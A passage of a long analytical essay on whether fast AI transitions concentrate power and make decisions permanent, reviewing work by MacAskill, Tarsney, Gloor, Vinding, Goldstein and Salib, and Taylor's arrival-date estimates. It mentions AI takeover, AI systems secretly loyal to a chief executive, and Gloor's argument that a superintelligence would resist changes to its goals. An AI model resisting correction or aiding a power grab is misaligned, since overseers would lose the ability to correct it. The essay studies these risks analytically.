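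Several powers could make a decision last by binding themselves to it together. Two countries could agree to have all their police and military AI systems enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know what they would do. Both might want this because it could prevent a war between them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *Liberalism Forever* that contracts, laws and elections already let people make commitments of different strengths and lengths, and that it isn't clear why anyone would prefer one that lasts forever. A treaty that expired after 50 years could prevent the same war.

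Having no outside competitors does require concentrated power. A world government, or a country far stronger than all the others, would not have to fear conquest or keep up with better-run neighbours. A world dictator could still step down or reconsider his values, but he would never have to defend them to anyone who disagreed. MacAskill also expects the people who fight their way to such a position to be more sadistic, narcissistic and psychopathic than average.

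A world with several powers could be similarly stable if defence became much easier than attack, because then none could conquer another. Castles and trench warfare gave defenders this advantage in the past, but new weapons always ended it. The advantage could be permanent only if eventually no important weapons were left to invent.

MacAskill thinks defence might have a lasting advantage over attack in space. If a star system is very hard to capture, whoever claims it first could keep it indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour the first to arrive, while an auction would favour the richest bidders. Even if owners later traded, the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy they could reach beyond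 it. One country may start the race to claim space far ahead of the others. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out.

Of these mechanisms, only the absence of competitors inherently requires concentrated power. The others could preserve a dictatorship, but they could equally preserve an alliance, a division of the galaxy among fifty states, or the moral opinions of the 2040s. So even if transformative AI makes decisions last, that is an advantage of a fast transition over a slow one only if concentrated power makes those decisions last longer or puts them within reach of people who would choose well.

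### The arithmetic of persistence

How long a decision lasts depends on how likely it is to be undone. Suppose it has the same chance r of being undone each year. It then survives t years with probability (1 − r)^t, and lasts about 1/r years on average.

| Yearly chance of being undone | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
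| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A government with a 1% risk of losing power each year would be unusually stable, but almost nothing it decided would still matter in a thousand years. Influencing the very long term requires a lower yearly risk than any human institution has clearly achieved.

But the risk need not stay constant. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. If, to use invented numbers, the government had a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods, it would have a 35% chance of still being in power after ten periods, or 10,230 years. A government with a 10% chance of falling in every decade would have almost no chance of lasting that long. If the risk also halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government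 would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The crucial decisions could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Christian Tarsney uses a similar calculation in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on the effects on the very distant future. He asks whether this view can be true if later times are harder to influence predictably. For each future date, his model multiplies what is at stake by the chance that the difference somebody made still exists, and adds up the results. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives his example of two ways to spend $1 million. It could fund public health in poor countries, which yields an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, or pandemic prevention research aimed at averting an existential catastrophe.

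Tarsney calls the events that erase such a difference "exogenous nullifying events". A good constitution stops making a difference when someone overthrows it, or when the world would have adopted an equally good one anyway. Even if it survives for a million years, it makes a difference for only 30 if the world would have adopted an equally good one 30 years later. The r in the table has to include both kinds of event.

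Even the effects of human extinction may not be entirely permanent. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

The total effect of a decision depends heavily on the yearly risk, r. If the same amount is at stake every year, the total is proportional to 1/r, so cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by 100. If civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions, the amount at stake might grow with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to 1/r⁴, and the same cut in risk multiplies it by 100 million.

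This matters because nobody knows r. Suppose someone thinks r has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 0.01%. They should give the decision about a 9% chance of surviving a thousand years, nearly all of which comes from the 0.01% case. If the stakes are constant over time, that case also accounts for more than 90% of the decision's expected value, and if they grow with the cube of time, it accounts for practically all of it.

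A 10% chance of very long persistence is still large enough to act on. Acting on a one-in-a-billion chance is harder to justify, even if the stakes are so large that it dominates the calculation. Tarsney's conclusions are mixed for this reason. The case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, however small the probabilities. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, which many people think should not decide what they do.

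### Whether AI is the ultimate lever

AI systems may lower r if they hold their goals more firmly than people do. Lukas Gloor, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls AI "the ultimate lever through which to influence the future". He thinks that in a world without superintelligence, the effects of good work fade as societies and their institutions change or collapse. A superintelligent AI could remain in control for millions or even billions of years, and it would have a reason to keep its goals, because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already has. For example, an AI whose goal is to cure diseases would resist having that goal replaced, since the change would probably mean fewer cures.

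Gloor also argues that people can influence the distant future without predicting what it will need, if they can create a powerful decision-maker that will respond well to whatever happens. His modest examples are the US Constitution and the League of Nations. The League failed to prevent the Second World War, but its founders influenced the United Nations, which still exists.

The US Constitution is weaker evidence than it seems that a few people's decisions can last, because the framers' institutions have persisted much better than some of their decisions. It has lasted for more than two centuries partly because Americans have amended it 27 times. One of those amendments, adopted after a civil war, abolished the slavery that the original had protected.

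In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding answers Gloor's essay point by point. His main objection is that Gloor's argument depends on a kind of system that may never exist: a single system far more capable than everything else, with all its abilities serving one goal. Vinding instead expects many specialised programs to improve gradually, with no single goal governing them all.

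He also doubts that such a system would keep its goal. A robot whose supreme goal is to play good chess, for example, would need a great many other abilities to acquire resources and defend itself, each with its own goals. Some of those parts might aim to keep the whole system running, and they could override the chess goal if it got in the way. People work somewhat like this, with competing drives, none of which wins permanently.

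The checks in MacAskill's account partly address this problem, because a stored original could notice that its successors had stopped caring about chess. But after a thousand years and many inventions, this would help only if the original still had the power to correct its successors and understood enough to judge them.

Vinding's other argument, which he takes from Robin Hanson, is that a society's values can drift even if every AI keeps its goals perfectly, because some members gain influence and others lose it. Suppose that two groups of AI systems never change their goals, that one starts with 99% of all resources, and that the other's resources grow 1% a year faster. The smaller group catches up in about 460 years. A monopoly on power would prevent this drift, and permanent borders in space might too, if each side had already used all the resources within its borders.

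Gloor's claim therefore depends more on concentration than MacAskill's does. Vinding also notes that religions and political ideologies have shaped history at least as much as important technologies. He suggests that spreading ideas, such as concern for suffering, may be the best way to influence how people use technology. Such ideas could do good in a wider range of futures, including ones where no single AI is in charge.

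### What history says about foreseeable lock-in

Garfinkel also doubts lock-in because few past decisions have had lasting and foreseeable effects. The major religions are his clearest examples of choices that did last. In 2018 he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon make a truly irreversible decision about AI, even if progress was quite rapid.

Early Christians made choices that still affect billions of people, but they could hardly have foreseen the Crusades or the Reformation. Some of the clearest examples of lasting effects that people could foresee are acts of destruction, since it is easier to make sure that something never returns than that something good continues. Pope Innocent III started a crusade in 1209 to wipe out Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 Cathars, by MacAskill's figures, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe, which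 was the lasting result Innocent wanted.

The historical record is good evidence of how long decisions lasted in the past. MacAskill claims that this will change, so he can accept nearly all of Garfinkel's history. But he has no example of his mechanisms working, because no AI can yet enforce a constitution and nobody has lived for 200 years. His estimate is fairly moderate. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction and AI takeover. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than a model.

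Garfinkel's concern about foresight would remain even if the mechanisms worked. People might make one vote per adult a permanent rule because it seems safe, without foreseeing that somebody might later be able to create a million adults in an afternoon.

### Whether markets and elections would undo an early advantage

Goldstein and Salib think that writers on the far future pay too little attention to institutions. They compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and the accumulation of wealth, and projected them forward to a crisis. Instead, in the richest countries, markets and democratic governments responded to those dangers. Wages rose, and the welfare state spread the gains.

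They make the same argument about early advantages. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. An owner who has more of a resource than he can use well gains by selling it to someone who can use it better. Hoarding it gives others a reason to invent a substitute. And if a firm has too much power, a democracy can break it up.

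Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil at its height, but competitors had reduced that to around two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. U.S. Steel made about two thirds of American steel when it was founded in 1901. A decade later, it made about half. The government sued to break it up and lost, but the company's share kept falling.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that trade might do less in space. If two owners each want as many resources as possible, value every extra star equally and don't mind waiting, one can gain a star only if the other loses it. Goldstein and Salib answer that owners could still specialise. One might be better at building spacecraft and the other at building computers, and both would get more out of their stars by exchanging what they know. This is a good reason to expect trade, but it doesn't show that trade would disperse ownership,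 because both could grow richer and keep all their stars.

Goldstein and Salib reply more directly to the lock-in paper, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from advanced AI to a dominant institution if the AI emerges in liberal democracies. They think even a single company that owned all AI labour would be in a weak position, because a majority of voters could vote to expropriate it.

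These limits on power work only if the losers obey court rulings and election results. Standard Oil complied with the Supreme Court partly because it had no armed force to resist with. A company whose AI systems ran the tax office, the police and the armed forces might not comply, especially if the systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive. Market competition would not constrain a ruler who could seize rivals' factories either. Goldstein and Salib say that the right to vote is hard to revoke without broad consent or a coup, but the coups report is about the second of those exceptions. Their argument shows that early advantages tend to fade while courts and elections work, but not that courts and elections will keep working.

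One reason to think decisions made by a few would last comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of why the rich accept democracy. When a revolution threatens, the rich would like to promise the poor a share of their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable. In this model, the rich share power because they fear revolt, and AI soldiers could remove that fear. Goldstein and Salib say it is hard to tell whether revolts will become less likely, since new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons. They add that AI systems with aims of their own might demand a share, as the poor did. AI whose only aim is to obey its ruler would not do this.

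Their argument also does not apply everywhere. China has leading AI developers and is not a liberal democracy. And if one country pulled far ahead in AI, there would be no court or electorate above it to protect people in other countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that a decision has a 1% chance of being overturned each year while courts and elections can still reverse it, and a 0.01% chance once a few people have permanently disabled them. The decision would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years if courts and elections were disabled, and almost no chance otherwise. If a fast takeoff raised the chance that someone disables them from 2% to 10%, the decision's overall chance of lasting that long would rise from about 1.8% to 9%. Speed would make long-lasting influence five times as likely, but only by making it more likely that people who had overthrown a democracy would make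 the decision.

Goldstein and Salib accept some lasting decisions. They worry that if each AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election, and they suggest rules to prevent this, such as capping the AI systems' total share of the vote. They think many of these rules would have to go into constitutions, where ordinary majorities couldn't change them. That would be an early decision designed to last, made while many people still shared power.

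## An estimate for three arrival dates

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill try to quantify much of this in a Forethought research note from January 2026. They ask where effort would do the most good if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The later the system arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. If it arrives in 2027, one of the current leading American companies very probably builds it. By 2035, a government project or different companies may have overtaken them, or China may be in front. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. One reason to expect China to gain is that by 2035, American export controls would have given it 13 years to get good at making its own chips (Toby Ord, *Broad timelines*, 2026).

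### Two ways to improve the future

Taylor and MacAskill separate work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work, such as preventing coups, that improves the future if no takeover happens. They measure the future's value on a scale where 0 is its value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable. The expected value of the future is then the chance of avoiding a takeover times the future's value without one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar model, which multiplies "Surviving" by "Flourishing".

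Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 60% and that the future would then be worth 0.2. Raising the chance to 61% adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the expected value, while raising the future's worth to 0.21 adds 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The value of each kind of work depends on how the other problem would turn out by default, since preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then wastes the future, and a good constitution is useless if AI seizes power anyway.

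The newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, has the general formula. If P is the chance of avoiding takeover, K is the value of the future without one, b marks the default and x marks the result of the best available action, the gain is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

This is PxKx − PbKb rearranged. It assumes that nobody can improve the future after a takeover, so it assigns no value to attempts to do so.

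Both kinds of work could affect the very long term. But the idea that a few powerful people would be easier to persuade than a whole society matters mostly for the second kind, since much of that work is getting people to use or share their power well.

### The chance that a few people end up in control

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people will control roughly all the world's resources within about a century, assuming AI doesn't take over. Taylor listed her inputs, so readers can rebuild her figures. She multiplied the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage by the chance that such a small group then controls it.

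| Taylor's inputs and what they imply | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration follows in China | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Extreme concentration follows in the US | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Risk through China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Risk through the US | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Total risk | 24% | 21% | 27% |
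| Risk in Taylor's own table | 24% | 20% | 25% |

The small differences in the last two rows are unsurprising for figures she introduced with "say".

The risk doesn't fall steadily as the arrival date gets later. Moving the date from 2027 to 2035 lowers the risk of an American coup by about 13 percentage points, because takeoff is probably slower and the world better prepared. But it also raises the risk through China by 10 points, which cancels most of the gain. For dates after 2035, little risk of an American coup remains, and the risk through China keeps rising.

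That result depends heavily on the 50% for China, which neither author justifies in any detail. With Taylor's other inputs unchanged, 2045 would be safer than 2027 if that figure were below about 41%, and 2035 would be more dangerous than 2027 only if it were above 66%.

MacAskill's risks are 19.9% for 2027, 13.5% for 2035 and 19.9% for 2045, so he also finds 2035 the safest date. For the same dates, he puts the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90%, 75% and 60%, and the chance that the United States beats China at 95%, 80% and 50%. He uses the same 50% for China and between 10% and 20% for the United States. To match his totals, the American figure would have to be about 21% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 16% in 2045. He doesn't explain why it would rise again after 2035.

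Both authors think a decisive advantage is very likely. Taylor's inputs imply a 95% chance if AI arrives in 2027 and 85% at each of the later dates. But neither Britain's industrial lead nor the American nuclear monopoly produced a decisive advantage, and American AI models have led Chinese ones by only about seven months. The lead may also be hard to keep. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If a decisive advantage were half as likely at every date, all of Taylor's concentration risks would halve, and so would the differences between the dates.

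### From concentration to the value of the future

The note's appendix lists four things that could go wrong, including concentration of power. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible, and that any one of the four would almost certainly rule out such a future. They therefore multiply the probabilities of avoiding each one, given that people have avoided the earlier ones.

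The second is another catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. The third is that too few powerful people have good enough values, meaning values that would lead to a near-best future if those people thought about them well. The fourth is that people fail to think well, for example by locking in an opinion too early, or fail to bargain with people who want something else.

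| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking and bargaining well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
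| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Product as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The published note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four chances multiply to 0.157. With the correct figure, the future is worth 75% more in 2035 than in 2045, rather than 93% more. MacAskill's 2045 figure is also slightly off, probably because of rounding. Neither correction changes the order of the dates.

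Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of nearly five for a 2027 arrival. Most of the difference comes from the third row, where MacAskill gives some weight to the possibility that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism (roughly, the view that everyone should aim for the greatest total well-being) have good enough values. But they agree fairly well on how the dates compare. On Taylor's estimates, the future is worth about 31% more with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 arrival, and on MacAskill's, about 56% more. The note gives 29% and 54%, calculated from the rounded products.

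### Whether concentration is the main cost of an early date

Taylor and MacAskill's tables don't support their claim that early arrival lowers the value of the future mainly by raising the risk of extreme concentration of power. Dividing each row's 2035 chance by its 2027 chance shows how much that row contributes.

| Change from 2027 to 2035 | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration | +5% | +8% |
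| Other catastrophes | −1% | −2% |
| Good enough values | +14% | +22% |
| Thinking and bargaining well | +10% | +21% |
| All four multiplied | +31% | +56% |

In both authors' estimates, extreme concentration of power accounts for less of the difference between arrival dates than the values of those in power or the quality of their thinking. Counting only the change in concentration, one author estimates that the future would be worth 5% more if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimates 8%.

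The estimates support the claim somewhat better if concentration is defined more broadly. The first row counts only groups of fewer than 20, so a world run by 100 people does not count as concentrated. Taylor and MacAskill both lower the third row for such worlds, because a smaller group is less likely to include somebody with good values. Taylor thinks this milder concentration is somewhat more likely on very early dates, when takeoff is rapid. If it explained the entire third row, concentration in the broad sense would account for a gain of about 20% for Taylor and 32% for MacAskill. But it can't explain the entire row, because Taylor also worries that people in a hurry will lock in values that are not quite right.

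The fourth row is even harder to interpret. Taylor expects an open society to be more likely in 2035, which should help people think. But she also reasons that a society that survived a sudden takeoff in 2027 without a coup or a war must be unusually competent, so she shouldn't rate it much lower. MacAskill, crediting Taylor, suggests that a state that tightly controls information might resist dangerously persuasive ideas better than a free one. He is especially unsure about this row, which he considers nearly as important as the third.

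The result also depends on the assumption about near-best futures. If a free and prosperous world already had most of the value of the best possible one, the third and fourth rows would matter less, and extreme concentration would account for more of the loss from an early date.

### How much people could change

The leverage of work against AI takeover depends both on these products and on how far somebody could reduce the risk. By Taylor's figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0021 in the 2027 scenario and 0.0027 in the 2035 scenario. Working on the 2027 scenario therefore has more leverage only for someone who could cut the risk by at least 1.3 times as many percentage points there as in the 2035 scenario. By MacAskill's figures, the ratio has to be nearly 1.6.

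Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Takeover is probably more likely if the arrival date is early, so there is more risk to reduce, and fewer other people will be working on reducing it. Funders probably don't meet the condition, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety in two years. New organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train. With a later date and a slower takeoff, the same money might pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers.

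More time also lets resources grow. The effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can, produced much of the early work on AI risk. It has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years, and about five to 55 times as large after 18. The top of that range is hard to believe, because more than a third of the money that donors had committed to the movement by 2021 came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt the following year.

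Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour later dates, such as 2045, for improving a future without a takeover. Their main reason is that humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if superintelligence arrives later. Governments and researchers will have had longer to prepare, and a slower takeoff would let people use weaker AI systems that they trust to monitor stronger ones. However, an early date makes it more likely that superintelligence will descend from today's models, which may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing.

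They don't estimate the chance of avoiding takeover at any date. If it were 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045 (invented numbers), the two dates would offer equal leverage only if someone could improve the future by a third more in 2027 than in 2045.

They don't conclude whether people could do more if AI arrives early. People who work on AI safety currently have close ties to the leading companies, and many work for them. They would lose much of that access if the US government took over AI development, and more if the lead moved to China. The field is also less crowded now, which the contest model predicts would help a small group. But people have only recently begun to study AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment in depth, and they might find much better ways to prevent them with another 10 or 20 years.

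This access is the best support in the note for the idea that a fast transition is easier to influence for the better, but it depends on personal connections that happen to exist in 2026. A fast takeoff in 2045 led by a Chinese government project might put just as few people in charge and leave the same outsiders with almost no access to them.

Other writers give early dates more weight. Compared with a scenario where the crucial decisions come between 2029 and 2036, a post in the newsletter Multiplier treats work as three times as effective if they come before 2029 and a third as effective if they come after 2036. It draws on arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks early scenarios are more neglected, and also easier to plan for because the companies, politicians and technical methods are already known. If the threefold figure described only how much takeover risk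 a person could remove, it would easily outweigh the 31% or 56% advantage of 2035. But the post adapts the figure from survey answers to a slightly different question, and says it may be totally wrong.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney also leans somewhat towards acting on earlier dates, partly because switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse. He notes that the answer may depend on how dangerous AI is overall. If the danger is low, most of it is probably in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, so help is needed there. If the danger is very high, early scenarios may be hopeless, and effort might do more in later ones, where humanity has a better chance.

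### How far to trust the numbers

Taylor and MacAskill call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Taylor describes several of her figures as "illegible guesses". They first expected later arrival to lead to a better future, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the method most important, especially the idea that people should ask what a future without takeover would be worth before deciding which date to prepare for.

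The agreement between their tables is weak evidence, because they worked together and shared arguments. Neither table has ranges around its figures.

Anyone using the note also has to supply a probability for each date, and these probabilities have changed a lot since January. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, the team member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%.

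If arrival in 2027 is twice as likely as in 2035, the 2027 date deserves more of the effort against takeover, unless people could remove about 1.5 times as much risk in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's figures, or 1.3 times as much by MacAskill's. However, according to the note, efforts against takeover probably have the most leverage on arrival dates two to ten years away, with direct work best suited to the nearer dates and funding to the later ones. The end of 2027 was about two years away in January 2026 but only one year away by December, which is below that range.

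### Why the arrival date is a poor measure of speed

The note compares arrival dates, but most of the ways speed might concentrate power depend on takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves after it arrives. Takeoff can be fast or slow whatever the arrival date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI research will be automated, but not how fast AI would improve afterwards, because the model doesn't treat good judgement about research as a separate skill.

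The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which comes from Lifland's group, covers both. In 17% of its simulations, improvements in research judgement alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less than about 70% as long as the one before. The share is 35% among simulations in which AI surpasses human programmers in 2027. Early arrival therefore goes with faster takeoff in this model, but most early arrivals don't lead to a takeoff that fast. Part of the correlation comes from the modellers' assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research judgement.

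Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't sure the correlation is real. If human-level AI arrives later, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods to reach human level may use it inefficiently. AI could then improve extremely fast by finding better methods.

Taylor lowers her estimate of the risk of an American coup for later arrival dates partly because she expects a slower takeoff, while her odds for the two countries change mostly because of geopolitics. One can vary either input while holding the other at its 2027 level.

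| Risk of extreme concentration | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Taylor's inputs change | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| Only the American coup risk changes | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| Only the odds for the two countries change | 24% | 27% | 33% |

With the odds for the two countries held fixed, the risk falls by more than half between arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2045. This is a much better fit than Taylor's totals for the premise that speed concentrates power. If Kokotajlo is right and later takeoffs are just as fast, the true figures could be closer to the last row, where every delay makes concentration more likely. Even the middle row probably exaggerates the benefit of a slow takeoff, because Taylor lowered the coup risk partly to reflect extra years of preparation, which a slow takeoff beginning in 2027 would not have had.

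## Whether easier influence is a reason to want speed or concentration

If speed does concentrate power, and a few powerful people are easier to influence towards good decisions than a whole society, that is a reason to prepare for fast, concentrated transitions. Whether to try to cause or prevent such a transition is a separate question, which depends mostly on how good the transition would be.

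The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | Fast, concentrated transition | Slow, dispersed transition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future by default | 20 | 60 |
| Value after one group's best effort | 25 | 62 |
| What the effort adds | 5 | 2 |

The group has two and a half times as much leverage in the fast transition. If both transitions are equally likely and the group can prepare for only one, it should prepare for the fast one, which raises the expected value of the future from 40 to 42.5. Preparing for the slow one is better only if the fast one's probability is below 2/7, or about 29%. But if the group prepares for the fast transition and also makes it ten percentage points more likely, the expected value falls to 39, which is worse than doing nothing. If it instead makes the fast transition ten points less likely and prepares for neither, the expected value is 44.

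Having more influence in a fast transition gives the group a reason to prepare for one, but hardly a reason to cause one. Causing it would make sense only if the group could then raise the transition's value from 20 to more than 62.

Preparing for a scenario can make it more likely. A researcher who joins the leading developer to be near the important decisions also helps that developer stay ahead. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic gained some influence over how the industry behaves, but they also added another strong competitor to the race.

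Forethought's note on arrival dates treats these questions separately. It can recommend that some researchers prepare for AI arriving in 2027 and still predict a better future if AI arrives in 2035.

### Arguments for a single power

The most practical reason to want few people in charge is to limit who has dangerous technology. If advanced AI makes it cheap to design a virus that could kill billions, everyone's safety depends on each holder of such AI. Suppose each holder independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly risk is then about 0.02% with two holders and about 63% with 10,000. 80,000 Hours accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous abilities, and that the risk of war between great powers would disappear if one country held all the power.

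However, restricting who has dangerous AI is different from restricting who decides how to use it. A democracy keeps tanks away from private citizens, but its voters, courts and legislature share control of the army. They could share control of a small number of very powerful AI systems in the same way. This depends on how strong the institutions are, since whoever runs the systems day to day might be able to ignore the legislature. Still, the argument supports a monopoly on certain weapons more than it supports a dictator.

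A single developer would also have no competitor to race against, so it could spend longer on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this effect in the case of a merger of all Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work). A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain racing and competitors have some reason to compete on safety and expose one another's failures.

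Merging the American AI projects would pool their computing power, which could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at the dangerous stage. But it might also intensify the race with China, which could merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American models, or blockade Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it awkward to pause.

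The third argument is that one decision-maker might reflect carefully and then get everything right. William MacAskill gives a mathematical version in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay that mostly recommends spreading power. He models the value of the future as the product of the world's scores on five challenges, with each score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the scores are independent because different people handle each challenge, the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. If one person handles all five and does equally well on each, it is 1/6, or about 0.17, even though the average score on each challenge is 1/2 in both cases.

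The advantage is big enough to make up for a fairly bad ruler. If the ruler's score were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.72, averaging 0.36, the expected product would be about the same as with many independent decision-makers.

But the gain comes from the correlation between the scores, and a wise electorate, or good AI advice that everybody uses, could also produce that by improving all five scores together. The model also gives the worst ruler a score of 0, which assumes he could do no worse than waste the future. If he could make it worse than nothing, for example by creating vast numbers of suffering beings, letting one person make all the decisions would raise the chance of the worst outcomes as well as the best. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but wants people to investigate it much more before acting on it, given how badly centralised power has turned out so far.

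### What a single power would lose

80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power would quite likely have other bad traits too, and that some might want to cause harm. It adds that even a ruler who began with good intentions would lose any incentive to keep them, because he could ignore other people's interests without consequences whenever they became inconvenient.

It also lists some replies, though it doesn't find them convincing. One is that a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents or censor the press. Another is that AI might create so much wealth that he could make everyone richer than today's richest people at little cost to himself. A third is that he might have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

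The reply about wealth is plausible for people living on Earth. Figures in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggest how generous a very rich ruler might be. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If a ruler of the galaxy gave away 6% of his income, everybody alive today could live very well, but most of the galaxy's resources would still go to whatever he happened to want.

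A single power is also worse at noticing its mistakes. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) gives the example of the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite and the first man into space but collapsed as the computer revolution was taking off. Its centrally run electronics city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley's many competing experiments. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Frey argues that central planners can manage standard operations but lack the local knowledge to cope when nobody knows which technology will work.

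A planner with superhuman AI might not have this weakness, since it could gather local knowledge automatically and run millions of its own experiments. That would fix mistakes about how to reach a goal. Mistakes about which goals to pursue would be harder to fix, because nobody could make the planner act on an unwelcome result. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

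The last loss is trade between people with different values. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord imagines Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in exchange Victoria gives 1% of her income to charities that fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice alone, but both think the exchange makes the world better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example with animal welfarists, who want to reduce wild animals' suffering, and people who want nature left alone. Each side can expect a value of 50 from a winner-takes-all contest, but gets 60 for certain by compromising, because the welfarists can choose the methods that least offend the other side.

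Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how groups with different moral views could divide up space. People with ordinary moral views might be content with a wonderful Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible could take the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, but only if both had some power to bargain with. Suppose one person in a hundred would, after reflection, hold the right moral view. A single ruler chosen at random would have a 1% chance of being such a person, a random group of 20 would have an 18% chance of including at least one, and a random group of 1,000 would almost certainly include several.

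The best counter-reply I know to this line of argument in the literature on compromise is that groups able to trade can also threaten each other, whereas a sole ruler has nobody to threaten him. A group that cares little about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a group that does care hands over its resources. On views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

 

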